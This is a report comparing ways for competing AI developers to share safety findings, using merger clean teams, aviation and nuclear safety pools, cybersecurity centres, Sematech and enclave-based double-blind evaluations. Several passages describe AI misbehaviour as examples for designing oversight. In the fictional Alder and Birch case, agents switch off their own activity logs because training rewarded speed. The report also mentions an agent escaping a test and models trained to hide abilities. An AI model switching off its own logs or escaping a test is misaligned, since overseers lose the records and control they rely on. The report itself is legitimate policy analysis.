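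Next, the companies choose the team, many of whose members are outside lawyers, accountants or consultants. The FTC staff recommend excluding anyone responsible for pricing, strategy or competitive planning, and having outside lawyers vet every member, including late additions. Terms.Law's *Competitor Due Diligence*, a practitioner's guide to drafting clean team agreements, sorts people into categories with different access rights.

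A written agreement lists the clean team's members and forbids them to share what they learn with anyone else, as AmCham Malaysia's *Clean Team Agreements* explains. In a December 2024 agreement quoted in Law Insider's *Clean Team Agreement Clause Samples*, the recycling company Renewi limited its sensitive information to outside advisers and specified employees of its buyer.

The team reads the documents in a separate data room, usually a restricted website that blocks downloading and emailing. Someone also has to check whether readers could work out confidential information by combining two documents that are harmless on their own. If one file lists contracts by value with the customers' names blacked out, and another ranks the largest customers, anyone with both can fill in most of the names.

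Before the buyer's executives see the team's report, a lawyer removes anything too specific. The executives might learn that 80% of revenue comes from contracts with at least two years left, but not which customers signed them or what they pay.

If the deal fails, the clean team's members destroy the files and any analysis based on them. They still remember what they read, so many agreements also bar them from sales or pricing jobs in the overlapping business for some months.

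### Aggregation and ageing

Clean teams' reports rely heavily on aggregation (combining figures so that nobody can recover the individual ones) and ageing (waiting until a figure has lost most of its value). From the 1990s until 2023, the American antitrust agencies gave health care companies a rule of thumb for both. They would normally not challenge a survey of prices or wages if an outside body ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each published figure combined data from at least five providers, with none accounting for more than 25% of the figure.

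The agencies withdrew this rule in 2023. Officials argued that modern data analysis could extract useful information even from old, pooled figures.

AI developers would struggle to meet the old standard anyway. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a figure about unreleased ones might combine data from only two or three companies. Three months is also a long time to wait for a safety warning, and a training method can still be useful after that delay.

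### A careful exchange that survived in court

The best-known test of these safeguards is a lawsuit over the merger of two American health insurers, UnitedHealth and PacifiCare. They began talks in January 2005, while each was preparing to offer drug plans under a new government programme. Both also negotiated with Omnicare, the largest supplier of drugs to nursing homes. In July UnitedHealth agreed to pay Omnicare 12% less than the average wholesale price. In December PacifiCare got a bigger discount, and after the merger UnitedHealth switched to PacifiCare's contract. Omnicare sued, claiming that the insurers had used the merger talks to conspire against it.

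The trial court's opinion, *Omnicare, Inc. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc.* (2009), describes how the insurers protected their secrets. One confidentiality agreement limited information to UnitedHealth's deal team, and a second limited the most sensitive material to a clean team within it. PacifiCare's outside lawyers reviewed documents before UnitedHealth saw them. UnitedHealth wanted to be sure that PacifiCare's drug plans wouldn't lose a lot of money, but its antitrust lawyer wouldn't let it see the nursing home contracts.

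An actuary working for UnitedHealth met PacifiCare's staff to compare average bids for the government programme. The staff were still working on PacifiCare's bid, so he brought UnitedHealth's figures in a sealed envelope for someone who wasn't working on it. He then withdrew from UnitedHealth's dealings with the government because of what he had learned.

Even these companies broke their own rules. A member of UnitedHealth's deal team testified that the team had consulted colleagues outside it because it couldn't otherwise judge the relevance of what it was learning. The judge said this raised concerns that sensitive information had leaked. The actuary rushed his report so that lawyers could remove anything sensitive, but the court record doesn't show whether they read it or who opened the envelope.

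Averaging also hid less than it seemed to. PacifiCare told UnitedHealth that it expected to pay pharmacies an average of 16% below the wholesale price, and five months later Omnicare accepted exactly that rate.

The insurers won anyway. The judge found that the evidence fitted independent decisions at least as well as a conspiracy, and the federal appeals court in Chicago agreed in January 2011. According to Robins Kaplan, the law firm that defended UnitedHealth for much of the case, the appeals court saw only "generalized and averaged high-level pricing data, policed by outside counsel". Reasonable safeguards can therefore protect companies in court even if they work imperfectly, though the ruling doesn't show that nobody used the information.

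### What happened without a clean team

In July 2021 the oil producer Verdun agreed to buy EP Energy for about $1.4 billion. Verdun competed with EP in Texas, and its sister company XCL competed with EP in Utah. According to the government's complaint in *United States of America v. XCL Resources Holdings, LLC* (2025), XCL halted EP's new drilling as soon as the companies signed. EP gave XCL "almost-unfettered access" to its site designs, customer contracts, prices and daily production reports. Verdun noticed that some of EP's Texas contracts were priced below the market and told EP to raise the prices, which EP did.

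The companies settled in January 2025 for $5.68 million, which the Justice Department called a record for gun-jumping in the United States. EP, which had given away its secrets, paid half, and the two companies that received them paid the rest. The settlement also requires the companies to use clean teams in some future deals with competitors, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Secures $5.68M HSR Gun-Jumping Penalty From 2021 Deal*.

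If the complaint is accurate, this is unusually direct evidence that a leak changed a competitor's behaviour, because Verdun read EP's prices and then had EP raise them. However, Verdun could order the increase only because it had already taken control of EP, which a clean team wouldn't have prevented.

In the European case, which involved much larger sums, the telecoms company Altice signed a deal in December 2014 to buy PT Portugal, a direct competitor, for €7.4 billion. The European Commission's *Case M.7993* (2018) found that managers from the two companies met three times in the next few months, before the Commission had cleared the merger. Altice's managers learned PT Portugal's latest profit margins, its plans for keeping business customers and detailed costs of its network. PT Portugal's finance chief warned against involving more staff in the meetings, writing that "there is no need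 to run risks".

The Commission fined Altice about €125 million, mainly for exercising control over PT Portugal too early, and counted the information exchanges as part of the evidence. Competition Policy International's *EU Court Upholds Altice Gun-Jumping Fine* reports that an EU court later cut the fine by €6.22 million. A further appeal, decided in 2023, made little difference.

Altice argued that its ten or so top managers had in effect been a clean team, because it told the managers of its Portuguese subsidiaries nothing. But the group included Altice's chief executive and its head of sales to businesses, both of whom a clean team should exclude. Altice also objected that aggregated, anonymous data are too vague to show what a company is worth. That objection is reasonable in general but weak here, because Altice had finished valuing PT Portugal before it signed the deal.

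The Commission also considered the exchange hard to undo, because "once the information is exchanged, the harm to competition has already been done". Fines can discourage other companies from doing the same, but Altice's managers would still know PT Portugal's margins.

### How often clean teams leak

There seems to be no published estimate of how often clean teams leak. XCL and Altice provide little evidence, since XCL involved almost no limits on access and Altice had no clean team. Omnicare is better evidence, but it is one case, and the lapses became known only because a supplier sued. The lawsuit produced millions of pages of documents and 62 depositions.

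Few leaks from clean teams would face close scrutiny. If a merger goes through, the companies become one and have little reason to look for a leak. If it fails, a company may suspect that its former partner is using its secrets but find this hard to prove. Companies still use clean teams, which suggests they find them worthwhile, though perhaps mostly as protection against lawsuits.

### Two laboratories with the same problem

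Suppose Alder and Birch, the fictional AI developers, each test an unreleased agent on long programming jobs. In a few runs, each agent switches off the log that records what it does. Neither company knows the other has seen this. Both send their records to a clean team consisting of a lawyer, two outside engineers, and a safety researcher from each company who has no part in training or product planning.

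The team finds a common cause. Both companies reward their agents during training for finishing jobs quickly. Logging slows the work down, so an agent earns more reward if it switches the log off. The team sends both companies this summary:

*Agents at two developers have switched off their activity logs in a small share of test runs. Rewarding speed in training can cause this. Keep logs where agents can't change them, and give no reward for a run with gaps in its log.*

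| What the clean team sees | What the summary contains | What Birch could still infer about Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Records of 9 such runs out of 300 at Alder and 4 out of 200 at Birch | "A small share of test runs" | Alder has an agent that can find its log and switch it off |
| Both models' names, sizes and planned release dates | Nothing | Alder had such an agent before the date of the summary |
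| How each company trains its agent | Rewarding speed can cause the problem | Alder rewards speed too |
| A new training method that cured the problem at Alder and also made its agent better at programming | Nothing | Nothing, but Birch doesn't get the method |

Leaving out Alder's name doesn't hide whose figure it is, since Birch knows which two companies took part. An exact average of only two companies' figures would also reveal Alder's, because Birch could work it out from its own. A vague phrase like "a small share" is safer, and Birch doesn't need the exact number to fix its logs.

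The team can explain the cause at little risk because both companies already reward speed. Birch learns that Alder does the same, but it doesn't learn a new technique. A third company that had never tried rewarding speed might learn one from the summary. The team should therefore write a different summary for companies outside the exchange, perhaps with only the advice about where to keep logs.

The team could issue its summaries once a quarter so that their dates reveal less. That delay would be fine for a minor flaw in a model that only a few employees use, but not if the model were about to be released to customers.

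### Where the comparison with mergers breaks down

A merger usually ends within months, and the need for secrecy ends with it. Kramer Levin's *Practical Pointers for Pre-Merger Information Exchange in Transactions Between Competitors* explains that the limits on sharing information exist largely so that the companies will still compete if the deal fails. Lawyers can relax them once regulators have approved the deal and closing is imminent. AI developers that exchange safety information have no closing date, so their clean team would learn more secrets every year, and readers of its summaries could compare one with the next. If "a small share" in the March summary became "about half" in June, Birch could guess that Alder had a new model.

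The developers could treat each problem as a separate deal, with its own clean team and a date for destroying the files. But a researcher who must stay away from model training for six months after each case may spend most of their career waiting out these restrictions. Good researchers are unlikely to accept that without generous pay and a promise of interesting work afterwards.

Merging companies also have more reason to follow a clean team's rules than AI developers coordinating on safety do. Each merging company expects to share in the combined business, and FTC staff warn that they may open a separate investigation if they find an improper exchange while reviewing a merger. No agency routinely reads what AI developers send each other about safety. The developers could pay an outside auditor to check the clean team's files, but the auditor would then know their secrets too.

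Finding suitable members is even harder. An accountant who has never set a price can read a price list, but most people who can tell why an AI agent switches off its log train agents themselves. Outside evaluators such as METR, which already keeps its own teams separate, could supply some members. Academics and retired engineers could also help, but their knowledge goes out of date quickly. A team without enough expertise would be tempted to ask colleagues for help, as UnitedHealth's did, and in an AI company those colleagues might be designing the next model.

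An antitrust lawyer reviewing the reports can spot a price or a customer's name, but probably wouldn't realise that a remark about how long an agent worked before it failed could help a competitor. AI developers would need an engineer to review each report alongside the lawyer.

The most serious difficulty is that a clean team can average a thousand prices into one harmless figure, but it can't average a single technical idea such as Alder's new training method. A description detailed enough for Birch to use would give Birch the method, and a vaguer one might not fix the problem. The team can still tell Birch that a fix exists, but as with the rumour about fluid equations, that might be enough to prompt Birch to look for it.

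A clean team is therefore more useful for finding out whether two companies have the same problem than for sharing a valuable solution. Alder's executives would have to decide whether to give Birch the method. They might be more willing if Birch paid for it, as pesticide companies do when they rely on a competitor's safety studies.

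## Industry consortia in aviation, nuclear power, cybersecurity and chips

A clean team usually works for a few months, but some competitors have shared sensitive information for decades. American airlines pool records of their flights, nuclear operators inspect one another's plants, and banks warn each other about hackers. American chipmakers formed a consortium, Sematech, to spread technical knowledge, whereas the participants in a safety exchange try to avoid spreading it.

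| Arrangement | Who holds the information | What others don't see | Who sees what | What keeps members in line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation (ASIAS) | MITRE, a non-profit research organisation | Names of crews and airlines | Airlines see their own figures and the industry's; the regulator sees mostly pooled results | Agreements on use; an airline that loses trust can stop contributing |
| Nuclear power (INPO) | An institute run by the operators | Nothing, since evaluations name the plant | The plant gets a full report, other chief executives see its rating, and the public sees neither | Pressure from other chief executives, and the cost of insurance |
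| Cybersecurity (sharing centres) | Each industry's centre and everyone it notifies | The sender's name, if the sender wishes | The sender decides, using a colour label | Exclusion from the centre |
| Chips (Sematech) | The consortium and its members | Whatever a company chose not to bring | Members first, other American companies later | Compulsory dues, but no means of compelling candour |

### Aviation

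The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the industry launched the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme in October 2007. Airlines supply two main kinds of confidential data: flight-recorder logs of a plane's speed, height and position, and voluntary crew reports about things that went wrong. The FAA generally doesn't punish pilots for honest mistakes that they report, so they have a reason to disclose errors nobody else noticed.

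MITRE removes the names and combines records of the same event into what ASIAS calls a "flight story". For example, a pilot might report a rushed landing, while the recorder shows how steeply the plane came down and radar shows that a controller turned it towards the runway late. If MITRE finds the same pattern in ten airlines' landings there, the cause is probably the airport's procedure. One airline would struggle to establish this from its own flights.

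MITRE is a trusted intermediary, a body that collects information from competitors and returns it only in filtered form. Ed Walsh, who heads aviation safety analysis at MITRE, recalls that MITRE first had to show airlines it could protect their data and keep them anonymous. Removing an airline's name from a report doesn't always hide its identity. Delta is the main airline flying Boeing 717s from Atlanta, so if a report mentions that aircraft and airport, readers can almost certainly tell that it is about Delta.

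Participants may use the results for safety but not for punishment. A similar exchange among air traffic control organisations has stricter written rules. CANSO's *Safety Data Governance* (2024) bars members from using one another's data for commercial, competitive, punitive or litigation purposes, or for regulatory oversight. American airlines' safety staff meet twice a year at a closed event called InfoShare, according to *Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS)*. Attendees can see who is speaking, so the airlines rely on confidentiality instead of anonymity.

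DOT OIG, the Transportation Department's inspector general, reports that by September 2020 ASIAS had data from 41 airlines, which the FAA said covered 99% of air carrier operations. The number of accidents it has prevented is harder to establish. MITRE (2021) reports that the risk of dying on a domestic commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, and credits several programmes and regulations. ASIAS existed for only the last 15 months of that period. An FAA official told The Washington Times (2013) that ASIAS had helped officials adopt 16 major safety initiatives. After an early study of where planes' ground-collision warnings went off, the FAA changed some routes and minimum altitudes near San Francisco Bay.

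No public evidence shows an airline using the pool against a competitor. Courts are a more likely source of leaks. In 2008 a federal court in Kentucky ordered the airline Comair to give its crews' voluntary reports to families suing over a crash. Congress later barred the FAA from releasing such reports under the Freedom of Information Act, but a court can still order an airline to hand them over.

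Keeping airlines anonymous also makes the data less useful to the regulator. An FAA inspector who knows that rushed landings are common, but not which airline has the most, doesn't know which airline to inspect first. In 2013, the inspector general complained that inspectors had limited access to the data. The FAA conceded to The Washington Times that confidentiality agreements partly restricted what it could do, but argued, probably correctly, that airlines wouldn't share the information otherwise.

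Safety data helps prevent accidents only if someone acts on it. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The federal accident investigators found, in the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, that the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters there but didn't analyse it enough or act in time. Washington Examiner's *NTSB* reports testimony that air traffic staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility look bad. The Army was unaware of some of the risks, according to the news site FedScoop. These failures were inside the FAA and the Army, so an agreement between airlines would not have fixed them.

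### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. A similar valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, but the lesson hadn't reached the crew in Pennsylvania. In December 1979 the American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly to warn every plant about near misses at the others.

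About every two years, INPO sends a team of its staff and experts from other utilities to each plant. They watch the operators at work, test them in a simulator and inspect maintenance, then rate the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The plant's managers receive a detailed report. At a closed meeting, the utilities' chief executives see how every plant did, by name. The political scientist Joseph Rees described this in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' belief that another accident anywhere could put them all out of business.

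Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's influence to this private but highly critical review and to the involvement of chief executives, who must attend the meeting on evaluations. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors in Michigan but knew less about two coal units in Ohio. Chief executives also run the institute. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes a board of 12 chief executives and 2 presidents of member utilities.

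The utilities jointly own Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures their plants against damage, requires them to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Federal law also requires every operator to help pay for an accident at any plant if the damage to the public exceeds that plant's own insurance. An operator can owe more than $150 million for each of its reactors, so it has a direct interest in finding out which other operators are careless.

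INPO can't close a plant, but its pressure can force executives out. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after operators were found asleep on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without much effect. After the shutdown, it took its complaints about the company's management to the board of directors, and the two top executives soon left.

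American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO began. They produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and have averaged around 90% since the early 2000s. INPO's Jeff Place gives most of the credit to the utilities' own teams (*Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, American Nuclear Society, 2026). Regulation also became stricter after 1979, and no study can easily separate its effects from INPO's because INPO covered the whole industry from the start. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, damage that neither INPO nor the government had noticed.

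INPO gave the regulator reports on incidents on condition that it didn't publish them. In 1984 a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the regulator withhold them, reasoning that companies would stop volunteering information if the government released what they normally kept private. Confidentiality helps companies be candid, but it also prevents people living near a plant from finding out its rating.

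Nuclear operators risk less by being candid with one another than most companies would, because their plants rarely compete directly. For most of INPO's history, a utility sold electricity to customers in its own territory at prices set by a state regulator. A Michigan utility that learned how a Florida plant trained its operators couldn't use this to take the Florida utility's customers. Since the late 1990s many plants have sold electricity on wholesale markets, where some compete with one another. The economist Catherine Hausman (2014) found that safety didn't deteriorate at plants that moved to this system, though she didn't measure how much they told one another.

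### Cybersecurity

In 1998 President Clinton called on industries such as banking and electricity to set up information sharing and analysis centres. The one for financial companies opened the following year and now has thousands of members. A bank that suffers an attack can send the centre the internet addresses the hackers used, or a digital fingerprint of their software. The centre passes the warning on, without the bank's name if the bank prefers.

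Senders control how far a warning travels with the Traffic Light Protocol, which British officials devised in the early 2000s. It has four labels:

- **Red:** only the people who receive it directly, such as those in the meeting, may have the information.
- **Amber:** recipients may tell colleagues and clients who need to know. A stricter version excludes the clients.
- **Green:** recipients may share it within their wider community but not publicly.
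- **Clear:** anyone may have it.

A bank can label parts of the same report differently, such as red for the name of the employee whose account the hackers used, amber for the hackers' method and green for their internet addresses. The labels aren't legally binding by themselves, so a centre that wants to punish a breach has to rely on its membership agreement. They also restrict who may see information but not how recipients use it. Without breaking the label's rule, a recipient could use an amber report to work out which security products a competitor buys.

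Many members take information without giving any. Warnings are useful to receive, but sending one takes staff time, may worry the lawyers and reveals that hackers got in. The 2015 cybersecurity law was meant to encourage sharing, and the Department of Homeland Security built an automated exchange to go with it. By mid-2018 more than 190 organisations had signed up, but only six outside the federal government were sending anything. The number of warning signs shared through the exchange fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because a federal agency that had been a major contributor stopped sharing.

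One remedy is to give information only to members that supply some. NEI, the nuclear industry's trade association, runs its annual survey of fuel costs on this "give to get" basis. An outside firm collects the figures and returns only combined results, so no utility sees another's costs. The rule works for fuel costs because they are easy to define and every utility has them. It works less well for security warnings, because a member could send worthless ones to keep receiving information. Cutting off a small bank that has nothing to report would also leave it exposed, and hackers could use it to reach other members.

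In a controlled experiment, Marie Vasek and Tyler Moore (2012) sent reports about hacked websites to the people responsible for them. Within 16 days, 62% of the sites with a detailed report were clean, compared with 45% of those with no report. A brief report worked no better than none. The experiment involved website owners, not competing companies, but it suggests that removing details from a warning to protect its sender can also remove most of its value.

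The clearest leak in this field helped attackers rather than a commercial competitor. Microsoft tells selected security companies about flaws in its software shortly before it publishes the fixes, so that they can update their products. In 2012 code for exploiting one of these flaws appeared on a Chinese website. Microsoft traced the leak to one of the companies, Hangzhou DPTech of China, and expelled it from the programme. By then the code was public, which put customers who hadn't installed the fix at greater risk.

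### Chips

American chipmakers formed Sematech in 1987, when Japanese companies were overtaking them. Its 14 members included Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments. Each paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million (Irwin and Klenow, 1996, *High-tech R&D subsidies*). The government paid almost half of the annual budget of about $200 million. More than half of the 400 technical staff were on loan from members for 6 to 30 months, and took what they learned back to their companies.

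Sematech's original plan was to develop better production methods in a shared factory in Austin, Texas. That required companies to show competitors how they made chips, and they held back. The Los Angeles Times' *Chip-Making Partnership Suffering Growing Pains* (1991) reported that members "would not commit their best engineers" and were spending far more on their own programmes. *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), by Congress's auditors, the GAO, reported however that members' representatives rated the quality of the loaned staff as high or very high. But these representatives helped to oversee the programme they were judging, and Sematech had changed its strategy by then.

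Sematech shifted toward working with the companies that make chipmaking machines. Its spending on projects with them grew from less than $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, out of a budget of $233 million. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) concludes that the main reason for the shift was members' reluctance to share production methods critical to their success in the market. All the members could benefit from better machines without revealing how they used them.

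The machine makers then worried about leaks to their own competitors. Sematech moved most of the projects from its own building to the suppliers' sites, and the suppliers generally kept the rights to the results. Information can also leak through a machine, which may store the settings of the last company that used it. An offshoot of Sematech later issued guidelines for protecting these settings, production rates and diagnostic data, according to the technology news site CIOL.

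Some of the secrets had little value. GAO found that in many cases members had been protecting similar trade secrets and struggling with similar problems. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, recalls in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* that open discussion helped companies avoid duplicated work and dead ends. *Technology Roadmaps for Compound Semiconductors* reports that before the mid-1980s most makers of the most common kind of chip assumed that over half of what they knew was proprietary, but most later found that over half was not. AI developers may also be overestimating how much of their knowledge is proprietary, though they can't easily find out without showing one another their secrets.

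### What membership did to research spending

Irwin and Klenow tested whether Sematech raised or lowered its members' total research spending. Spending should have risen if Sematech committed members to research that each would otherwise have left to others, and fallen if it let them share work they would otherwise have duplicated.

They compared research spending as a share of sales at 71 American companies from 1970 to 1993, controlling for each company's usual level, its age and industry-wide changes. Membership was associated with a fall of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points. They took 1.4 points as typical, which amounts to about $300 million a year, or 9% of the research spending in their sample. The fall fits the sharing explanation better.

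Their model also shows how useful Sematech's work would have been to each member. Imagine 14 equal members that each pay 1% of sales, and a government that matches them. Sematech then spends 28% of one member's annual sales. If each Sematech dollar replaces *θ* dollars of a member's own research, the member's total spending, including its dues, falls by

(28*θ* − 1)% of sales.

A fall of 1.4% requires a *θ* of about 0.086, which means each Sematech dollar would replace less than nine cents of research at each company, or about $1.20 across all 14.

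The evidence for these numbers is weak. The sample included only six of the 14 members, and companies chose whether to join. Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, reanalysed the data and found mistakes in the published results, including one estimate that was close to zero when corrected. They also found that many of the 71 companies, unlike the members, didn't manufacture chips. Their own estimates, which used better data, were still unstable, but on balance they too thought that members had probably cut research spending somewhat.

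Lower spending doesn't necessarily slow progress. Flamm and Wang point out that sharing can make research more effective even as its cost falls, and can make further projects worth doing. If two companies split the cost of the early stages, each may be able to afford a product it would otherwise have abandoned. Sematech's 1992 plan explicitly aimed to shorten the time between generations of chip technology. American chipmakers regained market share, but a weaker dollar and a trade agreement with Japan also helped. Most members kept paying after government funding ended in 1996, which suggests they thought the arrangement worthwhile.

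Sematech tried to stop its results from leaking to companies that hadn't paid. At first, suppliers had to wait a year before selling non-members any machines developed with its help. Non-members and suppliers objected so strongly that Sematech suspended the rule in 1991, but members could still order and receive the machines six to nine months before non-members. Smaller chipmakers complained that they couldn't afford the dues or spare their best engineers.

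### Why candour was cheap, and whether it would be in AI

Airlines and nuclear operators share information partly because an accident at one company hurts the others. Passengers frightened by a crash may avoid flying, and an accident at one reactor can lead regulators to shut down similar ones. A disaster caused by AI could likewise bring strict rules for every developer. But smaller failures often help competitors. If one developer's agent deletes a customer's files, the customer can switch to a competitor, which doesn't have to pay any of the damages. A nuclear operator, by contrast, might have to help pay for another operator's accident.

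The incidents that airlines and banks report also reveal little about their product plans. A competitor can't learn which routes an airline will open next year from a rushed landing in Denver, or what mortgage a bank will offer next from a hacker's internet address. Jailbreaks are similar, which may be why members of the AI companies' forum have found them relatively easy to share. A report that an agent worked unaided for three days before escaping from a test is more like the production methods that chipmakers wouldn't show one another at Sematech, because it reveals what the developer has built.

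Anonymity is the hardest condition to reproduce because so few companies develop frontier models. Suppose a member of an exchange reads an anonymous report and knows its competitors well enough to tell which of them each detail fits. Suppose also that each detail fits one in ten competitors, independently of the other details. The table shows the chance that the reader can identify the sender because no other competitor fits every detail.

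| Details in the report | 6 members | 41 members | 5,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 66% | 2% | About 0% |
| Two | 96% | 68% | About 0% |
| Three | 99.6% | 96% | 0.7% |

With *n* members and *d* details, the chance of identifying the sender is (1 − 0.1^*d*)^(*n* − 2), because only members other than the reader and the sender could be mistaken for the sender. Real details are seldom independent, and readers often know less than this calculation assumes. Still, six developers can hardly stay anonymous to one another, and an exchange as large as the airlines' protects its members' anonymity only if MITRE removes nearly every distinctive detail.

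Admitting more companies would help hide who sent some reports. Fifty small developers could hide the sender of an ordinary jailbreak report, since any of them might have found the jailbreak. They would do almost nothing to hide the sender of a report that a model can break into well-defended networks, because everyone knows that most of the fifty have no such model. A developer with a clear lead may be the only plausible sender.

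INPO shows that an exchange can work without anonymity, since the chief executives of its member companies see one another's ratings by name. But a nuclear operator with a bad rating doesn't lose customers to other members, and one that left INPO would have trouble insuring its plant. If an AI developer got a bad rating, its competitors could use it in their sales pitches, and the developer could leave the exchange without losing its insurance.

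## The designs compared

Every arrangement for sharing safety information filters it at some point between the developer that has it and the competitor that could exploit it. The table compares seven such arrangements.

| Design | What passes, and in what form | Who sees it and who keeps it | When | If someone breaks the rules | What the filter costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum agreement | Reports of model flaws, attacks and dangerous capabilities | All six members see and keep them | When the sender chooses | No published penalty | Plans for safeguards don't pass, and a leader may stay silent |
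| Cross-testing | A model's answers, then the tester's findings | The two developers, and in 2025 the public | In 2025, after release | Loss of access | Findings come too late to stop a release |
| Embedded assessors | Internal records go in, a redacted report comes out | The assessor sees the records, readers see the report | During development, with the report later | Loss of access and reputation, or a contract claim | Nobody else can check conclusions based on redacted evidence |
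| Classified briefings | Warnings and test results, spoken or in summary | Cleared people who need to know; the government keeps the records | When officials approve | Loss of clearance, sometimes prison | Engineers must act without knowing why |
| Clean teams | Full records go in, a vetted summary comes out | The team, which later destroys its files; executives see the summary | After lawyers' review | Contract claims and antitrust suits | A single technical idea can't pass |
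| Anonymous pools | Incident records go in, patterns without names come out | An intermediary keeps the records, members see the patterns | After enough similar reports | Exclusion, or contributors leave | Nobody knows whom to inspect or ask for details |
| Public warnings | A statement of the danger, perhaps with scores | Everyone | When the developer chooses | No rule to break | Most defenders wait for details until a fix exists |

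The evidence in the rows on clean teams and anonymous pools comes from mergers, airlines and other industries, so it applies to AI only by analogy. AI companies have used versions of the other five designs, though the public record is clearer about what they agreed to than about what leaked.

### One finding, seven designs

Suppose an unreleased model from Alder, the fictional developer, has found 30 exploitable flaws in a free program that most web servers use to process images. It found only two of them in Alder's usual test, and the rest when testers tried a new elicitation method, in which many copies of the model kept shared notes on their failed attempts. Alder plans to release the model in eight weeks.

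The volunteers who maintain the image program need to know about the flaws. Other developers need to know the method, because someone using it with a model already on sale might find the same flaws. Hardly anyone needs to know the release date except the maintainers, who have to finish their repairs before the release, and a government that wants to test the model.

Under the forum's agreement, Alder could tell the other members about the capability the same day. The agreement covers flaws in AI models but not those in the image program, so the program's maintainers would hear nothing unless Alder also wrote to them. Birch, a competitor, would learn that Alder's next model is good at hacking. If Alder included the method, Birch could test its own models that week, but it could also use shared notes to improve its programming product.

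Cross-testing on the 2025 terms would not help for eight weeks, because those terms covered only released models. If Alder gave Birch early access, Birch would learn that a launch was near. It might still miss the danger, because it would use its own tests and, without Alder's method, might find two flaws instead of 30.

An embedded assessor could know about all of this within days. It couldn't repair the image program, but it could ask whether Alder had told the maintainers and object if Alder planned to launch before they had fixed it. Birch would learn nothing until the assessor published a report, and Alder could probably remove the method from the report.

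A government could quickly warn the operators of power grids and hospitals and ask Alder to postpone the launch. But many of the maintainers might be foreign volunteers without clearances, so officials would have to write an unclassified warning for them, which could take weeks. Birch would learn nothing unless someone leaked the briefing. An intelligence agency might also want to exploit the flaws before anyone fixed them.

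Choosing a clean team and negotiating its rules could use up most of the eight weeks. A team that already existed could try Alder's method on Birch's models and tell Birch only whether it found the flaws there too. Birch would then know that a better method existed and worked.

An anonymous pool is the worst design for this finding. The intermediary would have no other reports to combine it with, and members could easily guess who sent it. The pool would be more useful a year later, for showing how often new methods reveal abilities that ordinary tests miss.

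A public warning would reach everyone within hours, and companies could have staff ready to install the repairs. But if Alder named the program, attackers would know where to look. Birch would also learn about the capability. In Ding's model, a confidential channel leads to less pursuit because it keeps rivals from learning about such capabilities.

Alder can use more than one of these. Whatever else it does, it should report the flaws to the maintainers on the first day. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes, so eight weeks is short. If the repairs weren't ready, Alder would have to delay the release or block the model from hacking. It would still need a way to let Birch benefit from the method without revealing it.

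### Tests inside secure hardware

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts whatever it is working on, so that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, use one to test a model without showing the tester the model or showing the developer the questions. The procedure has five main steps:

1. One party rents a computer with an enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privileges.
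2. The enclave produces a signed hash of the software it is running. Each party compares the hash with the one it expects, to make sure nobody has altered the software.
3. The developer uploads its model and the tester uploads its questions, both encrypted. They can exchange mock versions beforehand so that their code works together.
4. Each party reviews the other's code. It can black out secret parts of its own code if a program confirms that those parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
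5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever they agreed should have it, and shuts down.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building similar protections into AI hardware, partly to stop developers from training a model to hide its abilities on specific test questions.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an early trial, in 2024, that used stand-ins for the secrets. Staff from Anthropic and the British institute tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a biology dataset. The process took about 28 minutes with everyone on the same call. Computation took 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

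On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind test of a proprietary frontier-class model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, asked the model questions that no model had processed before, on subjects such as cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own secret questions. OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google could see neither the questions nor the answers. NIST is also working with OpenMined on private testing.

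The pilot showed that two organisations will trust this procedure with real secrets, but it didn't implement the full design. AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect all the code that ran, because replacing all of Google's proprietary code with open code would have taken too much engineering. Google also owned the model, supplied the computer and ran the service that checked the enclave's signature. Enclaves are designed so that a computer's owner can't read them without the chipmaker's help, but in October 2025 academic researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves by attaching equipment costing less than $1,000 to the memory. A computer's owner is well placed to do the same.

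The pilot used a single AI chip, but the largest models need many, and an outsider might learn something about a model's design from the timing of messages between those chips. Because the questions are hidden, Google can't fix a bad answer until the tester describes it. A tester who wants to follow up a strange answer with a different kind of test needs approval for the new code.

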